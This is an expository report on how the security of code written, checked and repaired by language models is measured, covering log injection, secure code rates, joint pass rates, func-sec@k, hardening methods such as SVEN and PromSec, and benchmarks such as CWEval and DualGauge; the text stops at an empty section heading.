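# Measuring the Security of Code Written, Checked and Repaired by Language Models

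## Weaknesses, verdicts and the three tasks being scored

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text, including source code, and generate new text in response to requests. Developers use them to write software, look for security flaws in it, and repair those flaws. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way, to measure how well models do each job. Most coding benchmarks score only whether the code works. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that the leaderboards people consult when choosing a coding model rank mainly on functional tests, which check that a program does what the request described. Code can pass all of these tests and still let an attacker in, so security needs to be scored separately.

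### A type of flaw and a single flaw

Many programs keep a log, a text file with one line per event, which administrators read when they want to know what happened. This Python function adds a line to one:

```python
def record(log, timestamp, msg):
    log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

The function works. But suppose `msg` comes from a stranger, who sends the word "hello", then a line break, then some text in the format of a log entry. The log now reads:

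```
[12:04] Received: hello
[12:05] Received: admin logged out
```

The second entry is forged, and nothing in the file shows it. This flaw is usually called log injection. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, gives the example of a username that adds a false record of a failed login by the administrator. Attackers can also use forged entries to cover their tracks or implicate someone else, according to MITRE's *CWE-117*. The fix is to remove or escape line breaks before writing the message.

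The string inside `record` comes from real model output. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models write 380,800 short programs and found that Python samples typically put the message into the log unchanged, in this form. In every model family they tested, nearly all the working code for the log-writing tasks was vulnerable to the attack.

CWE-117 is the number for log injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. A CWE entry describes a kind of mistake, whereas a CVE identifier names one vulnerability in one product. In June 2025 the maintainers of Django, a Python framework for building websites, published CVE-2025-48432 for a log injection vulnerability in Django's own code, which wrote the path of a requested web page into the log without escaping control characters such as line breaks. They listed the affected versions and provided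 a patch. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE records.

The severity of a type of weakness can also differ from that of a particular instance, so counting weaknesses doesn't measure harm. GitHub's *Log Injection*, which documents an automated check for this weakness, rates the type's severity 7.8 out of 10. Django's maintainers rated their own instance "low" because the danger arises only when other tools or people interpret the logs.

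Code that a model has just written has no CVE because no product contains it yet, so benchmarks for writing code mostly sort their tasks by CWE, even when the tasks derive from old CVEs. Benchmarks for finding and fixing flaws usually start from specific bugs in real projects.

### Writing, finding and fixing

In the writing task, a model writes code in response to a request. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides a widely used set of 119 small tasks, covering 31 CWEs in five programming languages. The model receives the first line of a function, a comment that describes the intended behaviour and the libraries it may use, and it fills in the body. The comment gives no hint about security, because Peng and colleagues wanted to imitate a user who is not thinking about attacks. Functional tests then check ordinary behaviour, such as whether a message reaches the log, and a security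 test attempts an attack on the code.

The usual score is the secure code rate, the share of samples free of the weakness that the benchmark tests for. Code can pass this test without working, since a function that logs nothing is safe from log injection. Many papers therefore also report a joint pass rate, the share of samples that pass both functional and security tests.

Newer benchmarks for writing code use larger tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) removes code from existing projects and asks an agent, a model that can edit files and run commands by itself, to write the missing code. Each of its 150 scenarios comes in three sizes (function, file and repository). The agent may build and test the project but never sees the tests used to score its code.

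In the finding task, a detector gives a verdict on existing code, most simply a yes or no for whether each function is vulnerable. Much of this work uses PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions that, according to *Reva* (2026), pairs each vulnerable function with a benign version of it. A detector that reacts only to the general look of risky code will give both versions the same answer and get one of them wrong.

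A yes-or-no verdict is not much help to whoever has to repair the code. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) object that it leaves developers to locate the fault themselves, and their system has to identify the exploitable statements. For `record`, a full answer would give the `write` line, the weakness (CWE-117) and the reason, which is that `msg` may contain a line break. Finding weaknesses is scored by recall and precision, often combined into a single number, F1.

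In the fixing task, a model gets a vulnerable program and evidence of the flaw, and it writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The tasks in *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) are typical. The agent receives a codebase it can compile, a crash report, and a proof of concept (PoC), an input that sets off the crash. The score is patching success, the share of vulnerabilities for which the patch passes a stated set of checks.

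Repair scores depend heavily on those checks. A good patch makes the attack fail and leaves the program working, whereas deleting the log call from `record` stops the attack but breaks the logging. The top three agents that Shen and colleagues tested stopped the supplied PoC in more than 97% of tasks, but solved only about half once the checks included further attack inputs and normal behaviour. In *SoK*, a survey of automated repair, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) use "plausible patch" for a patch that has passed security validation but may still not fix the flaw.

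Human patches have the same problem. Django's maintainers had to issue a second release after their first fix because other parts of the framework still wrote to the log in a less safe way. Testing only the original attack route would have recorded the first fix as a success, because an attack through that route would have failed.

### What decides the verdict

Each of these scores needs something that decides whether a sample is secure, a finding true or a patch correct. The general term is an oracle. Five kinds turn up again and again:

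- A static analyser reads source code without running it and looks for insecure patterns, such as user input that reaches a log call with nothing on the way to clean it.
- A security test runs the code on an attack input and looks at the result, for instance by sending `record` a message with a line break in it and counting the lines in the log.
- A sanitizer is checking code that the compiler builds into a program, so that the program reports an error when it, say, reads memory it should not touch.
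- A model judge is a language model that reads the code, or another model's explanation of a flaw, and gives a verdict.
- Human review means that people with security expertise read the material themselves, often only a sample of it, because this is slow.

Oracles make mistakes and can disagree widely about the same code, so a weakness rate can't be interpreted without knowing which oracle produced it. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an older experiment on programs from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

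Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation, that a label from a static analyser is a property of the checker, whereas a passed exploit test is a property of the code. That seems right, though the test covers only the attack that its author thought of.

The choice of oracle matters so much for patches that *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) includes it in a checklist of what every benchmark report should state. Under that checklist, a report should state whether a patch only had to stop the PoC or also had to pass regression tests, the developers' own tests, or some combination.

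### Counting hits and false alarms

The scores for finding flaws come from a four-cell table. Suppose a detector examines 100 functions, 20 vulnerable and 80 clean. It reports 25 as vulnerable, 15 of them correctly.

| | Detector reports a flaw | Detector reports nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable (20) | 15 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) |
| Clean (80) | 10 false positives (FP) | 70 true negatives (TN) |

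Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the detector reports, TP / (TP + FN). Here that is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

Precision is the share of its reports that are real vulnerabilities, TP / (TP + FP), which gives 15 out of 25, or 60%.

The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of clean items that a detector wrongly reports as vulnerable. If it wrongly reports 10 of 80 clean items, the rate is 12.5%.

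The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of reports that are wrong. Both are calculated from the same ten mistakes, but the first divides them by the 80 clean functions and the second by the 25 reports. This detector's false positive rate of 12.5% sounds tolerable, but 40% of the warnings developers receive from it are false.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) notes that false alarms can overload the analysts who have to check them, while misses can make a detector unsafe to rely on without supervision. On the harder task of identifying individual faulty statements, the best precision Pinzger and colleagues obtained was 0.315, at a recall of 0.605. Their system found about six in ten of the faulty statements, but roughly two of every three statements it flagged were not faulty.

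The makeup of the test set strongly affects these numbers. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) uses only vulnerable functions. With no clean code there can be no false positives, so precision is 1.0 whatever the model does, as the paper acknowledges. Test sets with very little clean code also inflate precision, though to a lesser degree. The Center for Assured Software (CAS) at the US National Security Agency noted in an overview of its tool studies that its test cases held only one or two non-flaws for each flaw, so even a crude text search could reach a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

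A smaller decision is how to score a function when the model crashes or never reaches a verdict. *Reva* treats the function as benign, so a failure on a clean function counts as a correct answer.

The labels "vulnerable" and "clean", which decide whether a function belongs in the top row, are themselves the verdicts of an earlier oracle. *VulValidate* (2026) re-examined 35,849 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable, by building the old code and trying to trigger the flaw, and corrected 6,819 of the labels, nearly a fifth. Under the original labels, a detector that correctly cleared one of these mislabelled functions would have lost marks.

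### From a score to real security

A score, then, describes only how some code fares under a particular oracle. People who run software want to know whether an attacker can do harm, which is a broader question, and `record` alone shows how much the answers can differ.

GitHub's example of repaired logging code deletes line feeds and the pairs of carriage return and line feed that end lines on Windows. It leaves lone carriage returns, which OpenSSF lists among the characters an attacker can use to forge a log entry. The code would pass a security test that sends a line feed but might fail one that sends a lone carriage return. Neither test would detect an unrelated flaw, such as a missing limit on message length, which could let a stranger fill the disk.

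The severity of the flaw also depends on who can exploit it. It is a nuisance if only trusted staff can supply `msg`, but much worse if anyone on the internet can and another program acts on the log automatically.

Results on one body of code may not carry over to another. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-year exercise in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated static analysers. Recall was lower on convoluted C programs than on simpler Java ones, and it varied with the class of bug. The report advises anyone considering a tool to try it on their own code first. Language models now do much of the work that such tools used to do alone, and the same doubt applies to the models' scores. It is unclear how much a result on chosen code, under a chosen oracle, shows about software in use, which faces real attackers and has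 some flaws that nobody tested for.

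## Secure code rate, and code that is both secure and working

The best-known early figure on the security of generated code comes from a 2021 study in which Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot unfinished programs where common weaknesses were likely to appear. About 40% of the programs it produced were vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite this result alongside a smaller test of ChatGPT, in which only 5 of 21 programs were secure without further prompting. Expressed as secure code rates, the results are about 60% for Copilot and 24% for ChatGPT.

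Within two years of the Copilot figure, researchers were using the same kind of rate to show that they had made a model safer. A well-known example is SVEN, a hardening method published in 2023. It leaves the model itself unchanged and puts a learned prefix, a short sequence of numbers, in front of the request to steer the model towards secure code. The SVEN paper measures success by a "security ratio", the percentage of generated snippets that pass a set of CodeQL checks. To check whether the model can still program, it uses HumanEval, a separate set of general programming tasks that have little to do with security.

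Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, repeated the security half of this evaluation and got a security ratio of 93.7% for SVEN's prefix on CodeGen-2B, a small code model. This result doesn't show whether any of the snippets worked, because the functional tests ran on other tasks. A model could do well on both sets of tasks without ever writing a program that is both secure and working.

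### What to divide by

Suppose a model writes 100 samples. Sixty pass the functional tests, and 36 of those are secure. Another 30 run but fail the functional tests, and 27 of those are secure, perhaps because many never reach the dangerous operation. The last 10 don't run.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure share of all samples, if code that doesn't run counts as secure | (36 + 27 + 10) / 100 | 73% |
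| Secure share of samples that run | (36 + 27) / 90 | 70% |
| Secure share of working samples | 36 / 60 | 60% |
| Joint pass rate | 36 / 100 | 36% |

All four figures describe the same 100 samples, and a paper could call any of the first three a secure code rate. The rate is 73% when the oracle is an analyser that passes the ten dead samples because it finds no insecure pattern in them. A more careful researcher might keep those ten in the denominator but not count them as secure, which gives 63%.

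Published papers use different denominators for the secure code rate. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) divides by all generated samples. *Fortifying LLM-Based Code Generation with Graph-Based Reasoning on Secure Coding Practices* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides by samples that parse or compile. Others count only working code.

The choice of denominator can determine whether a method looks useful. GRASP, the method Patir and colleagues propose, leads a model through a list of secure coding practices and has it revise its code at each relevant one. On 38 of their 54 scenarios, GRASP raises the share of valid samples that are secure from 61% to 72% for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. But it also leaves more code that doesn't parse or compile, with 839 valid samples out of 950, compared with 939 for the unaided model. As a share of all 950 samples, secure code rises from 60% to 64%,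 so about two thirds of the gain disappears.

The functionality-security gap is the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate, which in the worked example is 60 − 36 = 24 percentage points. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working samples that are insecure, here 24 out of 60, or 40%. This rate matters most to someone who already runs functional tests and discards the code that fails, because it measures how much of the remaining code is insecure.

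The gap equals the functional pass rate multiplied by the conditional vulnerability rate (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24). It can therefore narrow either because working code has become more secure or because less of the code works. Only the first is progress, so the gap is hard to interpret without both rates.

Calling code "working" because it has passed a test suite is also a slight overstatement. Tests cannot prove a program correct, so Santos de Moura and colleagues prefer the term "functionally plausible".

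### One attempt or fifty

A model gives different answers to the same request, so researchers usually draw many samples per task and need a way to score the batch. The standard one is pass@k, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for functional tests. It estimates the probability that at least one of k samples passes. Peng and colleagues adapted it for CWEval, their set of 119 tasks. Their func@k is ordinary pass@k, and func-sec@k requires at least one sample that passes both the functional and the security tests:

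```
func-sec@k = mean over tasks of  1 - C(n-b, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here n is the number of samples for a task, b is the number that are both working and secure, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no sample that is both working and secure. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of groups with at least one.

If a task has 10 samples, 2 of them good, and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, of which C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures. The score is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. At k = 1 the formula reduces to the share of good samples, b/n, which is 0.2 for this task, so func-sec@1 is the joint pass rate averaged over tasks.

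The score at k = 1 estimates how often a developer who accepts the model's first suggestion gets code that is both secure and working. At k = 50, the score estimates whether the model can solve the task at all, given many attempts. If 5 of 100 samples for a task are secure and working, the task contributes 0.05 to func-sec@1 and 0.97 to func-sec@50. A developer benefits from the higher score only with a way to pick a secure, working sample out of the fifty. Functional tests can't do this because they also pass samples that work but are insecure.

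Func-sec@1 and func-sec@50 can move in opposite directions. When Peng and colleagues added a request for secure code to the prompts for Llama 3.1 70B, func-sec@1 fell from 39.6% to 36.9% while func-sec@50 rose from 61.8% to 65.9%. Whether the request helped depends on how many attempts the user is willing to check.

The meaning of the gap also depends on k. At k = 1, it is the share of samples that work but are insecure. At k = 50, it is the expected share of tasks for which fifty attempts include a working solution but no secure one.

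Secure-pass@k, which Patir and colleagues credit to the benchmark CodeGuard+, and Shi and Zhang's SecurePass@k have the same formula as func-sec@k. The formula doesn't specify how to decide whether a sample is secure. CWEval runs an attack, while RESCUE and GRASP both use CodeQL, so equal scores need not mean equal security.

*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the name func-sec@k for a different measure, which this report calls the conditional vulnerability rate. It defines the measure as 1 − c/n, where n is the number of working samples and c is the number of those that are secure. The formula has no k, and a lower score is better. In the worked example, CWEval's func-sec@1 would be 36% and this paper's would be 40%, and a reader could easily mistake the two for comparable figures.

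### Broken code that passes as secure

In January 2026 Tessa and colleagues tested how much of the apparent success of hardening methods comes from code that doesn't work. The three methods they studied were SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on security examples. In PromSec, GPT-3.5 Turbo writes code, an analyser checks it, and a second system repairs it and turns the repair into a better prompt. This repeats until the analyser finds no problems or the attempts run out.

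They ran all three on CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check behaviour and security together. The results below come from the benchmark's own prompts, with no attempt to trick the model. They counted refusals and empty answers as failures.

| Share of expected outputs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Not functional | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
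| Secure and working according to the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |

PromSec has both the best CodeQL score and the most broken code. One task was to write a function that reads data from a web request. PromSec's version treats the request as a Python dictionary, which it isn't, so the function crashes when the tests call it. CodeQL, a second analyser called Bandit and a model judge all classed the code as secure, which is true in the sense that it crashes before anything dangerous can happen.

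Tessa and colleagues conclude that CodeQL overestimates security by 7.4 to 21.6 times. This seems to overstate CodeQL's error, because the ratio counts both flaws that CodeQL missed and code that was merely broken, and CodeQL doesn't check whether code works.

The base models were also weak. The largest SVEN model, with 6.1 billion parameters, solves 18.6% of HumanEval tasks on the first attempt without a prefix and 16.9% with the secure prefix. Much of the code would probably have failed anyway, and we can't tell from the table how many of the failures the hardening caused.

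Measuring the effect of security tuning requires comparing the same model with and without it, on tasks that test both security and function. Peng and colleagues ran this comparison for SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B. In SafeCoder's own evaluation, which used separate test sets for security and function, the tuned model wrote much more secure code and worked as well as before. On CWEval, tuning lowered the functional pass rate at k = 1 from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the rate of code that was both secure and working from 13.8% to 7.4%. With fifty attempts per task, this joint rate (func-sec@50) fell from 58.4% to 24.2%.

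Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code instead of learning to write it safely. Their figures are consistent with this. The conditional vulnerability rate works out at 55% before tuning and 52% after, so the code that still worked was hardly any safer. The gap shrank from 17 points to 8 because tuning halved the amount of working code, so the gap alone would give a misleading impression of success.

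Shi and Zhang found a more extreme case in INDICT, a method they compared with their own. INDICT has several model agents criticise a draft for security and helpfulness over three rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the secure code rate from 63.7% to 79.8%, but the share of samples passing the functional tests fell from 82.8% to 19.8% and the joint rate fell from 53.7% to 16.0%. Of the methods compared, INDICT had the highest secure code rate on five of the six models and the lowest joint rate on all six.

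INDICT did improve security somewhat, as the insecure share of the Llama samples that still worked fell from about 35% to about 19%. But those samples may come from the easier tasks, and a method that breaks four programs in five is of little use even if the fifth is safer. The conditional vulnerability rate has the same flaw as the secure code rate, because neither counts the broken programs against the method.

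GRASP shows a milder version of the pattern. It raises the security rate to 80% or more for all four models that Patir and colleagues tried, but secure-pass@1 rises only for OpenAI's, from 0.47 to 0.58. For the other three it falls slightly, so a user who takes the first answer is slightly less likely to get code that is both secure and working. Patir and colleagues attribute the fall partly to outdated or unstable security libraries that the revisions bring in. They still conclude that GRASP maintains functional correctness, and it does score higher than the unaided models when more attempts are allowed. Gemini's score with GRASP rises from 0.38 at one attempt to 0.69 at ten, whereas the unaided models' scores stay fairly flat.

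*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, by Dai, Xu and Tao, reports a similar result from a broader comparison of four hardening methods on seven models. Many of the methods cut the base model's performance by more than half when code had to be both secure and working. The methods tend to delete the code related to the vulnerability without preserving what it did, and some produce text unrelated to the task. On average, 4% to 7% of samples, depending on the benchmark, went from secure to insecure after treatment, and in PromSec's worst case 24% did.

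### The same methods under altered prompts

Tessa and colleagues also rewrote the prompts to test whether the protection would hold. They had GPT-4o change only the natural-language parts, such as comments, and keep the task the same. One rewrite reversed security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". Another rephrased the instructions as a beginner's informal questions.

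Under the methods' original measures, the damage looks moderate. SVEN's ratio of 93.7% falls by 13 points with the inverted advice and by 9 with the beginner's questions. SafeCoder's falls from 89.0% to 80.6% and 86.3% respectively. PromSec's improves under every alteration tested, from 88% to as much as 98% with 200 lines of useless code scattered through the program.

An improvement under attack ought to arouse suspicion, and it did. Tessa and colleagues suggest that harder inputs trigger more rounds of repair, each of which gives PromSec another chance to satisfy the analyser. On CodeSecEval they could check what those rounds did to the code:

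| PromSec on CodeSecEval | Unaltered prompts | Inverted advice | Beginner's questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 98.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Not functional | 60.0% | 70.8% | 76.0% |
| Secure and working according to the unit tests | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The simple secure code rate rises slowly as more of the code stops working. For the other two methods, the share of code that is both secure and working ends up between 1.3% and 2.8%.

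SafeCoder's results also depend on the denominator. With the beginner's questions, its CodeQL rate falls from 64.8% to 37.3%, mostly because it produced no output for more than half of the expected files. CodeQL passed about 82% of the files SafeCoder did produce, compared with about 88% before.

This paper's headline result, that 3% to 17% of code is both secure and working under attack, comes from a "consensus" score that is supposed to count only code that passes every analyser and every test. Most of these scores are higher than the scores for the unit tests alone, which is impossible if both were calculated as defined. The unit-test figures are therefore safer to cite.

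### Thirty-two models on the same tasks

Hardening methods are mostly research projects on small models. A more practical question for most developers is whether ordinary models get safer with each new version. In October 2026 Santos de Moura and colleagues published the largest attempt so far to answer it. They tested three successive versions from each of seven model families. Two were OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and the other five, Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, have downloadable ("open-weight") models. They also included smaller, cheaper models where a family had them, for 32 models in all. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, which makes the 380,800 programs mentioned earlier.

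CWEval is suited to measuring whether code is both secure and working because every task comes with two reference solutions that pass the functional tests, only one of which also passes the security test. Every task can therefore be solved securely without losing functionality, so nothing in the tasks forces a gap between how often a model's code works and how often it is both secure and working.

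The joint rate at k = 1 rises from the first version to the newest in every family, but no family closes the gap between the share of samples that work and the share that are also secure. Among the newest flagships, which date from February to July 2026, the share of all samples that work but are insecure ranges from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The next table shows how much the gap changed, in percentage points, from each family's first flagship to its newest. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

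| Family | One attempt (k = 1) | Fifty attempts (k = 50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | −5.0 | – |
| Z.ai | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | −3.7 | – |
| Google | – | −10.7 |

Google's functional pass rate rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and its joint rate rose by about as much, the largest gain in secure working code of any family. Because both rates rose together, the gap between them at one attempt hardly changed, so the gap alone would make Google look like the one family that had not improved. The insecure share of its working code fell from about 45% to about 30%.

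Progress wasn't steady either. At k = 50, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened at the middle version and then narrowed, which suggests that those middle versions no longer produced any secure answer to some tasks. Comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have missed this widening. OpenAI's gap was narrowest at its middle version, GPT-5, at about 0.10.

Cheaper models carry some risk, but 13 of the 22 comparisons between a compact model and its flagship showed no significant difference in the gap. The compact model was worse in 8 of the other 9. The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, which has a smaller gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro at one attempt. DeepSeek's compact model nearly matches its flagship on function but is less secure, so a buyer who compared only functional scores would miss this. Z.ai's compact model has about the same gap as its flagship only because it is weaker on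 both function and security.

Averages also hide differences between weaknesses. As with log injection, almost every model leaves nearly all of its working samples vulnerable to HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), which is the same mistake with line breaks made in the headers of a web response. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working samples against it, but its successor lost part of that gain. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which unescaped input reaches a web page, no longer appears in the working samples from OpenAI's flagship model but remains in all of Qwen's.

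Several newer models brought back mistakes that earlier ones had avoided:

- Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) got worse in the flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Older versions solved the task with a plain text search. The newest treat the user's search term as a regular expression, a small pattern language in which some patterns take an enormous time to match, and so hand an attacker a way to stall the program.
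- Out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), where a program reads memory it should not, had a rate of zero in GPT-4o and reappeared in OpenAI's newest models.
- Integer overflow (CWE-190) had all but disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro's working samples, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro does worse on it than any other family's latest release.
- Unsafe loading of outside data (CWE-502) affects nearly every working sample from DeepSeek's newest models.

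In the regular-expression case, the newer answer is arguably more capable because it does more for the user, but it also gives an attacker more to exploit.

The same weakness can be common in one programming language and rare in another, apparently because models take the easiest option available. In tasks that check signed tokens (CWE-347), 73% of working Go samples were insecure but only 4% of Python samples, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before it will decode a token. In tasks that deserialize untrusted data (CWE-502), 80% of Python samples were insecure and no JavaScript samples were. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, which most samples used, whereas the JavaScript loader is safe by default.

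Results for individual weaknesses are uncertain, though, because several come from only one or two tasks. CWEval is also older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data and inflated the newer versions' scores. That could explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain the regressions.

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study on the same benchmark, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Cannavale and colleagues, who introduced the gap and the conditional vulnerability rate, tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with 10 samples per task. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the study found that the gap narrowed for the two proprietary families but not for Llama, the only open-weight one.

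Neither study found a model family that closes the gap, and both found log injection nearly everywhere. Their figures for GPT are also close (from 0.36 to 0.14 in the earlier study, and from 0.30 to 0.13 in the later one).

Part of the disagreement is about whether "safer" means that a larger share of samples is both secure and working, or that security has caught up with function. Newer models are safer by the first definition in all seven of the later study's families, but they are not safer by the second definition in any of them.

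The other part is about open-weight models, and the later study has better evidence on them. All five of its open-weight families narrowed the gap significantly for at least one value of k, while Gemini 3.1 Pro has a gap about as wide as the 0.296 that Cannavale and colleagues reported for Llama 4 Scout. Santos de Moura and colleagues didn't test Llama, so the earlier finding about that family stands, but it does not generalize to open-weight models as a whole.

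### DualGauge and stricter tests

CWEval gives the model a function's first line and the libraries it may use. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides only a plain-language specification for each of its 307 tasks. Each task has several functional tests and several security tests. A language model judges whether an attack succeeded by reading a record of what the program did under attack. The main measure, secure-pass@1, requires a program to pass all of a task's functional and security tests.

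None of the ten models they ran directly reached 15% in any language. The best, GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning, did as follows in Python:

| GPT-5 (medium), Python | Functional | Security | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual tests passed | 73.2% | 72.7% | |
| Tasks with every test passed | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% |

The first row gives partial credit and the second gives none. The programs passed nearly three quarters of the security tests, but 65% of programs failed at least one, meaning that an attack succeeded. Among programs that passed every functional test, 62% failed at least one security test, so on these tasks, whether a program works gives almost no indication of whether it is secure.

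GPT-5's gap here is 24 points, compared with about 10 on CWEval, where the specification is fuller. Scores can also change a lot between versions of the same benchmark. *DUALGUAGE* (Pathak, 2025) reported on an earlier version with 287 tasks, in which the same model had a functional pass rate of 45.4% and a joint rate of 6.0%. A joint rate means little without the tests that produced it, and results differ again on repository-scale tasks.

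Coding agents, which can run and revise their own code, gave mixed results. OpenAI's Codex reached 24.3% in Python. OpenHands, an agent built on the same underlying model, reached 9.5%, and Claude Code reached 4.9%. Patir and colleagues found that OpenHands spent over half its actions searching for files and project notes in an empty workspace. When it tested its program, it used its own tests, which overlooked the same problems as the code. The tasks had no existing project and no supplied tests, so these results don't show that agents would do poorly in their usual setting.

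### Is the joint rate too strict?

Dai and colleagues think the joint rate is too strict, because it gives a sample that passes nine out of ten functional tests the same score as a blank file. Such a sample may lack only a few lines, perhaps for handling an unusual data type, which a developer can add quickly.

Some of the failures above support them. In one of Tessa and colleagues' cases, PromSec had to write a function that creates an encryption key. Its script was secure and created the key correctly but never defined the function, so the tests had nothing to call. In 14 of the 15 functional failures that the DualGauge team examined, the problem was the program's form rather than its computation. For example, the program wrapped its answer in an unexpected format or raised the wrong type of error. Because DualGauge's specifications give so little detail, some of those failures are wrong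 guesses about what the tester wanted.

The alternative that Dai and colleagues propose, SAFE@k, gives partial credit for function and none for insecure code. Each of k samples gets

```
secure × (e^p - 1) / (e - 1)
```

where "secure" is 1 or 0, p is the share of functional tests passed, and e is about 2.718. SAFE@k is the average. The exponential keeps the credit low for code that passes few tests. A secure sample that passes 90% of its tests gets 0.85, one that passes half gets 0.38, and one that passes a tenth gets 0.06. In the worked example of 100 samples, suppose that each of the 27 secure samples that run but fail passes half its tests and that the 10 dead ones pass none. The average score would then be 0.46, compared with a joint rate of 0.36.

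The security verdict applies to the code as it stands, before anyone adds the missing lines. For example, a version of the logging function `record` might format its message and return without writing to the log. This version is immune to log injection and might pass several formatting tests. The obvious repair is to add the `write` call, which introduces the vulnerability. SAFE@k would have credited the incomplete version as secure, even though the repaired version is not. A "secure" label is less informative the closer a sample's missing part is to the dangerous operation.

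Dai and colleagues don't propose partial credit for security itself, which would be even harder to defend because an attacker needs only one way in. The DualGauge team examined ten programs that had failed to keep out malicious input. Nine contained a guard, such as a list of forbidden words or a limit on length, that looked reasonable but didn't stop the actual attack. A guard that is nearly right may reassure a reviewer more than no guard would.

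The value of nearly working code depends on who receives it. For a developer who reads and finishes each suggestion, SAFE@k is a meaningful measure, provided that the finished code is checked again for security. When an agent's code goes into a product without human editing, the joint rate is closer to what the user gets.

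## How a sample is judged secure or insecure

Joint pass rates and SAFE@k scores both depend on a yes-or-no verdict on whether each sample is secure. In published research, this verdict often comes from a static analyser. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) surveyed papers from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Five of the nine secure code generation studies it lists used CodeQL. In several studies, people also inspected the code, but the papers rarely explained how the human judgements differed from the tool's.

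### Pattern rules and data-flow queries

The simplest analysers match patterns. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones, Bandit and Semgrep. Bandit parses a Python program into a syntax tree, which lays out its calls, assignments and other parts, and runs a set of checks on the tree. Semgrep compares code with rules that follow the syntax of the language. One Semgrep rule flags a Python web server that listens on the address 0.0.0.0 and so accepts connections from any network the machine belongs to.

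According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL turns source code into a database that includes the routes data can take through the program, and researchers then run queries on the database, each aimed at a particular CWE. A query for log injection would look for a route from a place where outside data enters, such as a web request, to a call that writes to a log.

Short samples often don't show where their input comes from. For example, the logging function `record` takes `msg` as an argument, but its code doesn't show whether `msg` comes from outside the program or from the program itself. An analyser that needs to find the entry point may report nothing, while one that treats every argument as untrusted will raise many false alarms.

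Analysers also miss a flaw when they have no rule for it, or when the rule covers only some of its forms. Peng and colleagues give the example of a CodeQL rule for careless checks of web addresses. The rule looks for certain methods, such as Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`, so it may miss a program that makes the same mistake another way. Some flaws have no pattern to match. For example, spotting a missing permission check requires knowing who is supposed to have access. According to *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL could analyse only the C and C++ files that compiled, so researchers have to decide how to count the rest.

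False alarms mostly come from a lack of context. Khan (2026), in the master's thesis *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on 75 web backends that three recent models had written, then checked the alerts by hand and found that 34% were false. For example, Bandit flagged a random number generator as too weak for cryptography, but the program used it only to simulate the outcome of a payment.

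### How much analysers miss

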